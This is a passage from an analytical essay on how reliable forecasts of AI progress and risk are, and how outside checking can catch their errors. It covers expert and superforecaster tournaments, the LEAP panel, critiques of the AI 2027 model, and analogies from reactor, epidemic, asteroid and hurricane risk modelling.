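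Participants hardly changed their minds after four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence neutrally, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

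The format may also be to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants describe teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and replies that took a week or more. Among the experts, 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most. McCluskey found the discussion spread too thinly over dozens of questions. None of the experts McCluskey met seemed to know much about machine learning, though they were only a small fraction of the total.

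The 3 percent figure is a poor guide to what AI scientists in general believe, because it comes from 29 people who volunteered for months of debate about risks to humanity. Of the experts in all fields, 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, seemed to favour the less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of experts, only five people, gave 0.24 percent. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. People who assume that others share their view will also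 score well if that view is the most common one.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute could compare the groups on accuracy. Four concerned AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and the fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students in the world. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

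| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Multiplying the odds from the four results gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four results depended on whether language models would improve unusually fast after 2022, and if they are counted as one question, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1.

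The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better results on AI may owe as much to a general expectation of rapid change as to any special knowledge of AI.

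Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the educated public who answered the same questions did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, the typical participant failed to beat two very simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Even so, an official who wants to know next year's value of a steadily changing quantity can get a fairly good estimate by extending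 the trend, and should ask how much an expensive panel would improve on it.

### A panel that keeps answering

In the summer of 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it sends questions to computer scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and puts the same questions to members of the public. Because the panel stays largely the same, the institute can repeat a question to see whether people have changed their minds, whereas in an ordinary survey the average may change because different people replied.

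*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports cautious first results. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by AI agents. This suggests that most panellists expected the event much too late, although an early success does not refute a 60 percent forecast. The average expert also gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but a reader of the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, disputed the institute's description of that question.

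Experts' forecasts varied widely, which a single median does not show. About half the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the panel's forecasts had changed only slightly after nine months. The new survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25. Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier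 answer.

The gap between experts and superforecasters on this question fell by half, more than it had during four months of organised persuasion in 2022. The most likely reason is that both groups had seen AI improve in the meantime. On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. For example, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

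The panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If most panellists do come to agree before 2100, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050. Together, the two medians imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

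Panellists also forecast time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was about 20 minutes short of the experts'.

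Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would have meant doubling about every seven months. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The report also gives horizons of up to 27 hours, but these are for 50 percent success on a new, harder set of tasks. A model's horizon is longer at 50 percent success than at 80 percent, so the 27 hours can't be compared with the panel's 3.4.

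### Todd's scorecard

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks four groups:

| Group | Todd's verdict | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow | Expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026; they reached $100 billion by July |
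| The public | Much too slow | Expected a score well under 23% on a hard coding test by the end of 2026; AI scored 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI experts | Too slow, but closer | In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for solving a major open mathematics problem was about 2054; it happened in 2026 |
| Company leaders | Slightly too fast | What they expected within six months took between six and 18 |

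Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. First, no one could tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd's estimates tended to fall halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, it was a mistake to think of scores as rising in a straight line. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so AI can score very low on a test shortly before mastering it.

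Todd's scorecard is useful, but its forecasts are not a systematic sample. They come mainly from Todd's March 2025 article, the panel questions Todd happened to answer, one well-known scenario and one survey of researchers. Most concern benchmarks or revenue, which have risen fast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economy-wide output or employment by now.

Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October. If a quantity only goes up, a forecast of it can be proved too low before the year ends, but not too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue, for example, may still prove too high. Scoring early therefore skews the results toward underestimates.

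Other sets of forecasts lead to different conclusions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts of AI progress in 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI did 20 percentage points better than expected. Most respondents expected human-level AI fairly soon, so they are a poor sample of forecasters in general, but they are an exception to Todd's "almost everyone".

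Todd scored *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project described, step by step, how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. The project has since changed its dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they raised to about 75 percent in July. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But the scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

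Selection matters most for company leaders, who also have a commercial interest in high expectations. AI Forecast Ledger's web page *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest" public predictions about AI and checks whether they come true on time. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad had come true. Three of the four misses were company leaders' predictions for 2025: Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

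Todd and the website can both be right, because the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. A year's delay may hardly matter to a minister deciding whether to start drafting a law, and the leaders' forecasts would have been better guidance than the superforecasters'. The delay might matter much more to an investor who borrowed money based on the same forecasts. Five predictions, chosen because they drew attention, are also far too few to establish how accurate company leaders are.

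### What AI researchers have said since 2016

The 2054 estimate comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey is the longest series of forecasts by people who build AI systems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues.

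Some forecasts in the series were plainly wrong. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do it, they said 2025. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved 13 years earlier, as noted above. Large revisions are understandable after a surprise like ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys. But forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, and these researchers have repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred.

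The dates also depend on how the question is worded. Some respondents give the year by which a milestone has, say, a 50 percent chance of happening, while others give the probability that it will happen by a fixed year. Both versions measure the same belief, yet Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine thousands of curves into one. Both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A headline year from these surveys is therefore uncertain by a decade or more, apart from any error in the researchers' own forecasts.

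The best-known result of the surveys is that the median researcher gives at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from advanced AI. Only 15 percent of those invited in 2023 took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. It also reports that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of machines smarter than humans.

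This answers the charge of bias well, but if people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure probably does not come from specialist knowledge. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim that they reflect such knowledge. It argues that they disprove the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried, and the surveys are convincing evidence for that limited claim.

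### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Someone who has forecast benchmarks well probably understands something about how fast AI improves. A survey after the 2022 tournament helps show how much of the disagreement about catastrophe depends on the pace of progress. The organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 again. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent.

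The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070, and six times with it. So most of the disagreement would have remained even if every superforecaster had accepted that assumption. The benchmark results bear on when AGI will arrive, which accounted for very little of the dispute.

Newer answers from the panel suggest that the speed of progress does matter, within limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid. If these were the only two possible futures, a reader who accepted both estimates, and whom the recent record persuaded to raise the chance of rapid progress from 25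 to 75 percent, should raise the risk from 4 to 8 percent. That is a large change for public policy, but it is small compared with the differences between forecasters. It also depends on the 2 and 10 percent estimates, which no benchmark has tested.

Forecasters drew different conclusions from the same progress. Between the summers of 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 6 to 15 percent. When the institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, most kept their old estimates.

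The same people answered the tournament's short-run and long-run questions. The institute found correlations close to zero between their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

One weakness of this result is that the accuracy scores combined AI with hydrogen prices, bioweapons and nuclear arsenals, and a person's accuracy on hydrogen prices has little to do with whether they understand AI. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more closely related to views about AI risk. As a group, the experts were both more accurate about AI and more worried about it, which hints at such a relationship, but four related questions cannot show that the accuracy and the worry had the same source. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended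 to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which a better understanding of language models would not explain.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either result will be evidence about the arrival of AGI, not about the harm that follows.

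Better forecasters may not remove the difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet established how far that skill extends to conditional questions, such as how the result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. How likely AGI would be to cause a catastrophe if it arrived is also a conditional question, and there are no past cases to learn from.

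## Published methods and outside checking

Forecasters of unprecedented events rarely have a relevant track record. Outsiders can still examine how the forecasters reached their numbers before the event, but only if the forecasters publish enough for someone else to repeat the work.

### What a stranger needs to see

Suppose an engineering firm announces a 10 percent chance that a dam will fail by 2040. A critic who has only that number can't check it. Each additional piece of information the firm publishes can help critics find a different kind of mistake.

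| What the firm publishes | What a critic might find |
|---|---|
| The exact question | "Failure" includes leaks that would harm nobody |
| The data | The rainfall record leaves out the wettest decade |
| The model and its code | The code treats two floodgates as independent, although one cable powers both |
| How it collected and combined engineers' judgments | Four engineers said 2.5 percent and one said 40, which average to 10 |
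| Results under other assumptions | The estimate falls to 1 percent if the concrete ages slightly more slowly |
| Past versions | Last year's estimate was 2 percent, and the firm has changed only one input since |

Most people will never look at the published methods. They benefit only if someone competent does and the firm then corrects any errors that person finds.

### When a summary hides the uncertainty

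In 1975, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk from nuclear power stations. No accident at a commercial reactor had killed members of the public, so its team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, calculated the probability of an accident from the probabilities of its steps. The engineers drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and follow it through the success or failure of each safety system. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that branch has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. The team added up the branches and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

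Few people read the technical volumes. The short Executive Summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other hazards. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

The commission later asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was an advance and that regulators should use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the margins of error were "greatly understated". It also found the calculations very hard to follow, even though the team had published them at length.

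One of their objections concerned safety systems that might fail together. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million uses. If the failures always have the same cause, both pumps fail together once in 1,000 uses. When Rasmussen's team did not know which rate was closer to the truth, it often took the geometric mean of the two, here about once in 32,000 uses. Nothing about the pumps justifies that figure, and the true rate could be about 30 times higher or lower.

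The reviewers were harsher about the summary, which they called a poor description of the study. Its comparisons counted deaths soon after an accident but left out later deaths from cancer, and it included too little about the uncertainty. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as larger contributors to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. So the part of the study that the reviewers praised was a useful guide to the sources of danger, even though people had placed too much confidence in the number that reached the public.

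### Reproducing a forecast and testing it

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that an uncontrolled Covid-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. A week later, the government ordered a lockdown. Anyone could roughly check the estimate from the team's stated assumptions. If 81 percent of 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9 percent of them died, there would be about 470,000 deaths.

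Outsiders could not check the estimates of how many lives each policy, such as closing schools, would save. The estimates came from a simulation of people in households, schools and workplaces, and the team had not published the code. Ferguson had written the code more than 13 years earlier to model influenza, and described it as thousands of lines of undocumented C code.

The team released a version of its code in late April, after software engineers from Microsoft and elsewhere had helped tidy it. Critics soon found that two runs could give different results even when they started from the same random seed, the number that is supposed to determine a simulation's chance events. Some concluded that the forecast was worthless, and some were suspicious because the team had not released the original code. Then Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the released code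 and got results close to those the team had published in March.

Eglen confirmed that the code produced the published numbers, but this check could not establish that they were right. Edeling, Coveney and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, tested how much the results depended on the inputs. Of the model's 940 inputs, 19 mattered most, and the simulation magnified the uncertainty about them by up to 300 percent. This sensitivity was a more serious weakness than the untidy programming that drew most of the criticism.

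This checking came too late to affect the decision, because the code came out a month after the lockdown began. In March, the government's best protection against an error in one program was advice from other teams, which used separate models and had reached broadly similar conclusions.

### Why an asteroid's odds rise before they collapse

Astronomers routinely compare separate calculations. In December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, and astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Observatories around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which publishes them. NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian service called NEODyS then each compute the odds of an impact with their own software. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025 and the European agency's at 2.8 percent.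 A week later, both were close to zero.

The odds rose and then fell sharply because of how astronomers narrow down an orbit. Early measurements can only narrow an asteroid's position years ahead to a long, thin strip of space. If Earth lies in the strip, the chance of a hit is roughly the share of the strip that Earth covers. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres across, so a strip 1,000,000 kilometres long gives a 1.3 percent chance. When better measurements shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres, the chance rises to about 3.25 percent if Earth is still inside and falls to zero if it is outside.

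If every position along the first strip is equally likely, Earth has a 40 percent chance of staying inside the shorter one. The new figure will be 3.25 percent if it does and zero if it doesn't, so the average is 0.4 × 3.25, or 1.3 percent, the same as before. The rise in the odds from 1 to 3 percent was therefore no reason to expect a further rise. Of every 100 asteroids with a 3 percent chance of impact, about 97 will miss, and the odds for those must eventually fall to zero.

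The centres' agreement was good evidence that none of them had made a serious programming error, but weaker evidence that the measurements were right, because all three used the same ones. The centres also rely on the same laws of motion, which centuries of observation have confirmed. No comparable theory exists for epidemics or AI progress, so separate teams forecasting them may agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

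### Checking a model that stays secret

Florida's regulators need to know whether hurricane models are sound, because insurers use them to justify what they charge homeowners. But the firms that sell the models to insurers do not want competitors to see the code. In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers, the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. An insurer can use a model in setting home insurance rates only if the commission has accepted it.

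The commission publishes its standards, and each firm files a public document explaining how its model meets them. A team that includes specialists in meteorology, engineering, statistics and computing then visits the firm to inspect the code and question the staff. State law allows the commission to discuss trade secrets in closed session before it votes. The public can read the standards and learn the result of the vote, but has to rely on the reviewers' assessment of the code.

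Outside review can stop a firm from changing an important assumption unchallenged. In 2006, a leading modelling firm, Risk Management Solutions, stopped basing hurricane frequency on the long-run record and adopted a higher rate for the next five years, partly on the advice of a small panel of scientists. Its estimates of insured losses rose by 40 percent on average across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast. For home insurance rates, Florida accepted only a version of the model that used the long-run record.

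An accepted model can still be inaccurate, and accepted models can estimate quite different losses for the same houses. Florida has therefore also paid for a public model, built at Florida International University, which regulators can compare with the commercial ones. Similar arrangements might suit AI forecasts that depend on companies' private data, provided the reviewers are independent of the companies.

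### What open code revealed about AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the code of its timeline model with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI can complete with 80 percent success. The horizon was then 15 minutes, and the model estimates when it will reach a threshold. One of the two main forecasters set the threshold at six weeks of human work, and the other, Eli Lifland, at ten years.

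Hundreds of people commented on the scenario before publication, though some saw only parts of it. Two months after the release, titotal (2025), a computational physicist working in spare time, went through the code, only about 300 lines, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The most surprising discovery concerned the shape of the growth curve. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

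4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length within 45 months, however short the tasks it could do at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model still gave a median date of 2035. The forecasters gave little reason for choosing 10 percent and did not allow for any uncertainty about it. With 5 percent, reaching tasks of any length would have taken 90 months.

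titotal also found places where the code and the published explanation did not match. The second version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, supposedly began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The fitted curve suggested that AI would match the best humans on the test between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation did not use this result. Each forecaster had entered a personal estimate instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the fit had informed the estimates. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the estimates in one of its tables.

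The project had widely shared a graph as its prediction, but the graph did not come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points, which would have made the fit look worse. Lifland compared the graph with runs of the model and agreed that it did not represent them.

When run backwards, the model also implied that AI research was moving 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated in the same document that AI tools had sped up progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

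In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the project traced much of this last discrepancy to a bug and calculated that fixing it would move the median by about nine months. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the project's own, moved the simpler version's median, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It rejected most of titotal's other criticisms, but later decided that it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight.

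A correction of more than two years is very large for a forecast about the next few years, and almost a million people had visited the scenario's website within weeks of its release. The project deserves credit for making the errors discoverable and for paying the people who found them. But publishing the code was not enough to protect readers, because *AI 2027* had spread widely before anyone examined the code in detail, and even people who ran it could miss most of the problems. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier attempt by an outsider who distrusted the unusual growth curve and set its probability to nearly zero, but missed many of the faults titotal found.

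### A share mistaken for a probability

A critic sometimes needs only the exact wording of a question to check a forecast. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, looked up the wording in the report's appendix. The institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios at the end of 2030, so the 23 percent was an expected share of votes, not a probability of rapid progress.

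Bouchard compared the mistake to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote as a 55 percent chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows how much the two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 85 percent of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20 percent to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 percent. An expert with the same beliefs about AI but a lower opinion of the panel's judgment would give a different share.

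The best answer also depends on the scoring method. The institute used squared error, under which the expert's best answer is the average, 35 percent. Under absolute error, the same expert should answer 20 percent, the share in the more likely case. Few people probably worked this out during a long survey. One participant, a superforecaster, admitted answering the wrong question.

An author of the report at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. The institute changed the wording on 2 December, after titotal took up the argument and less than three weeks after Bouchard's first post. According to the revised report, the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording corrects the description, but the missing probability cannot be recovered because nobody knows which question each person was answering.

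The Forecasting Research Institute had a good reason for the unusual format. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal suggests asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding separate questions that the institute can score. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked for the probability that most panellists would agree that AGI existed. This avoids confusing a share with a probability but still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

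One of the researchers also complained that critics had focused on one of 18 questions, and said the report's main findings had other support. titotal accepted this, but the announcement gave the 23 percent figure twice, and people who quote a long report tend to pick out figures like that.

### Who does the checking

The Lewis group worked at a regulator's request, and Florida's reviewers have legal authority to keep a model out of use. By contrast, titotal and Bouchard were volunteers who happened to take an interest. Sarma and colleagues consider this typical of AI forecasting. They find that a single team or person usually builds each influential timeline model, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions.

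One partial exception is a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative by comparing the computing power used to train it with that of the human brain. Her model drew thoughtful criticism of its central assumptions. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten, and critics pointed out that people who disagreed about such inputs could accept the calculation and keep their old timelines. Rival groups build competing models in climate science and economics, but none did so here.

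The critique of *AI 2027* is consistent with this finding, since Sarma and colleagues complain that checking isn't systematic. The AI Futures Project's reply to titotal describes a second example, a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which some important inputs were far off. Correcting them moved the median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Because these mistakes had made the date too late, while those in *AI 2027* had made it too early, readers can't compensate for unchecked models by always adding a few years.

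Sarma and colleagues recommend that funders pay for permanent checking at several institutions, all independent of the companies whose future they forecast. The reviewers would challenge the main assumptions, publish how much the results change under different ones, and compare past predictions with events. This would cost much less than building AI systems, and both AI cases suggest that skilled reviewers can find important errors in a few weeks. Checking would be less useful for inputs that the available evidence can't settle.

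### The limits of openness

titotal's critique includes a good demonstration of this problem. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. titotal then draws six curves that someone could defend, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in about ten years, never, or at several dates in between. A reader could inspect every line of code behind these curves and still have no way to choose among them.

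The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique but defended building the model. It argued that people have to guess when AGI will arrive to make decisions such as whether to go to law school, and that anyone who ignores the subject is in effect assuming AGI is far away. The project thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also argues that in several places titotal demands too close a match with past data.

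The project is right that people who refuse to model the future still have to guess. But a model can make a guess look like a measurement. Most people who saw the graph of *AI 2027*'s prediction could not have known that its steepness reflected someone's choice, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on the forecast. A commenter on titotal's post gave *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, as an example of a model that may have been worse than none. Politicians used the paper to defend spending cuts, but a spreadsheet error had left five of 20 countries out of an average.

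A bad model can also produce a good forecast. AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* described, but Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of its time. That accuracy is a reason to take its forecasters' judgment seriously, but it doesn't justify the growth curve they put into the model.

Expert judgment is hard to disclose. In *Confidence in risk assessments*, the statistician Jonathan Rougier (2019) points out that experts form their opinions over decades of study and discussion, and that nobody can demand a complete account of how they did it. Rougier proposes that experts instead give, along with a probability, a range that they are 90 percent sure will contain the probability they will state in, say, five years. Outsiders can check that range against the later probability.

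An astronomer who gives an asteroid a 1.3 percent chance of hitting Earth might say that, with the better measurements expected next month, the figure will lie between zero and 3.25 percent. A forecaster whose median date for a superhuman coder is 2027 might say they expect next year's median to lie between 2026 and 2032. Readers would then know not to plan around the exact year, and could check within a year whether the forecaster had been overconfident.

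Rougier also sees a danger in this, because experts whose opinions have moved outside the range they gave may be tempted to report a number just inside it.

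## Independence from interested parties

Most people will never run a forecaster's code, and some forecasts rest on confidential company data. People who can't check the evidence often ask what the forecaster stands to gain. The answer should affect how much weight they give the forecast, though an interest doesn't make a forecast wrong.

### What an interest does to a warning

Suppose a county has 1,000 old bridges and 5 percent of them, or 50, are dangerous. A public inspector with nothing to gain warns about 80 percent of the dangerous bridges and about 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms. A warning about a particular bridge therefore raises the probability that it is dangerous from 5 percent to 40/135, or about 30 percent.

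A firm that sells bridge repairs examines the same bridges. It warns about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 60 percent of the safe ones, which makes 45 correct warnings and 570 false alarms. Its warning raises the chance that a bridge is dangerous from 5 percent to only 45/615, or about 7 percent. The firm catches more dangerous bridges than the inspector does, but its warning is weak evidence of danger because it would probably have warned about a safe bridge too.

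A warning can also be more credible when it goes against the interests of whoever gives it. A toll company loses money whenever a bridge closes, so it might warn about only 30 percent of dangerous bridges and 1 percent of safe ones. People should therefore believe its warnings more readily than the inspector's.

| Who is speaking | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
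|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspector | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Repair firm | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Toll company | 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |

By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds of danger by the first rate divided by the second. That ratio is 8 for the inspector, 1.5 for the repair firm and 30 for the toll company. If three repair firms warned independently, their warnings would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, raising the chance of danger to 15 percent. But if all three warn because they want the contract, the second and third warnings add no evidence.

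People discount an interested party's claims only when they have to take them on trust. If a repair firm publishes a photograph of a cracked girder, any engineer can judge the crack, regardless of who took the picture. But the engineer still has to trust the firm about the other girders, because it may have photographed only the worst one.

### How audiences judge interested sources

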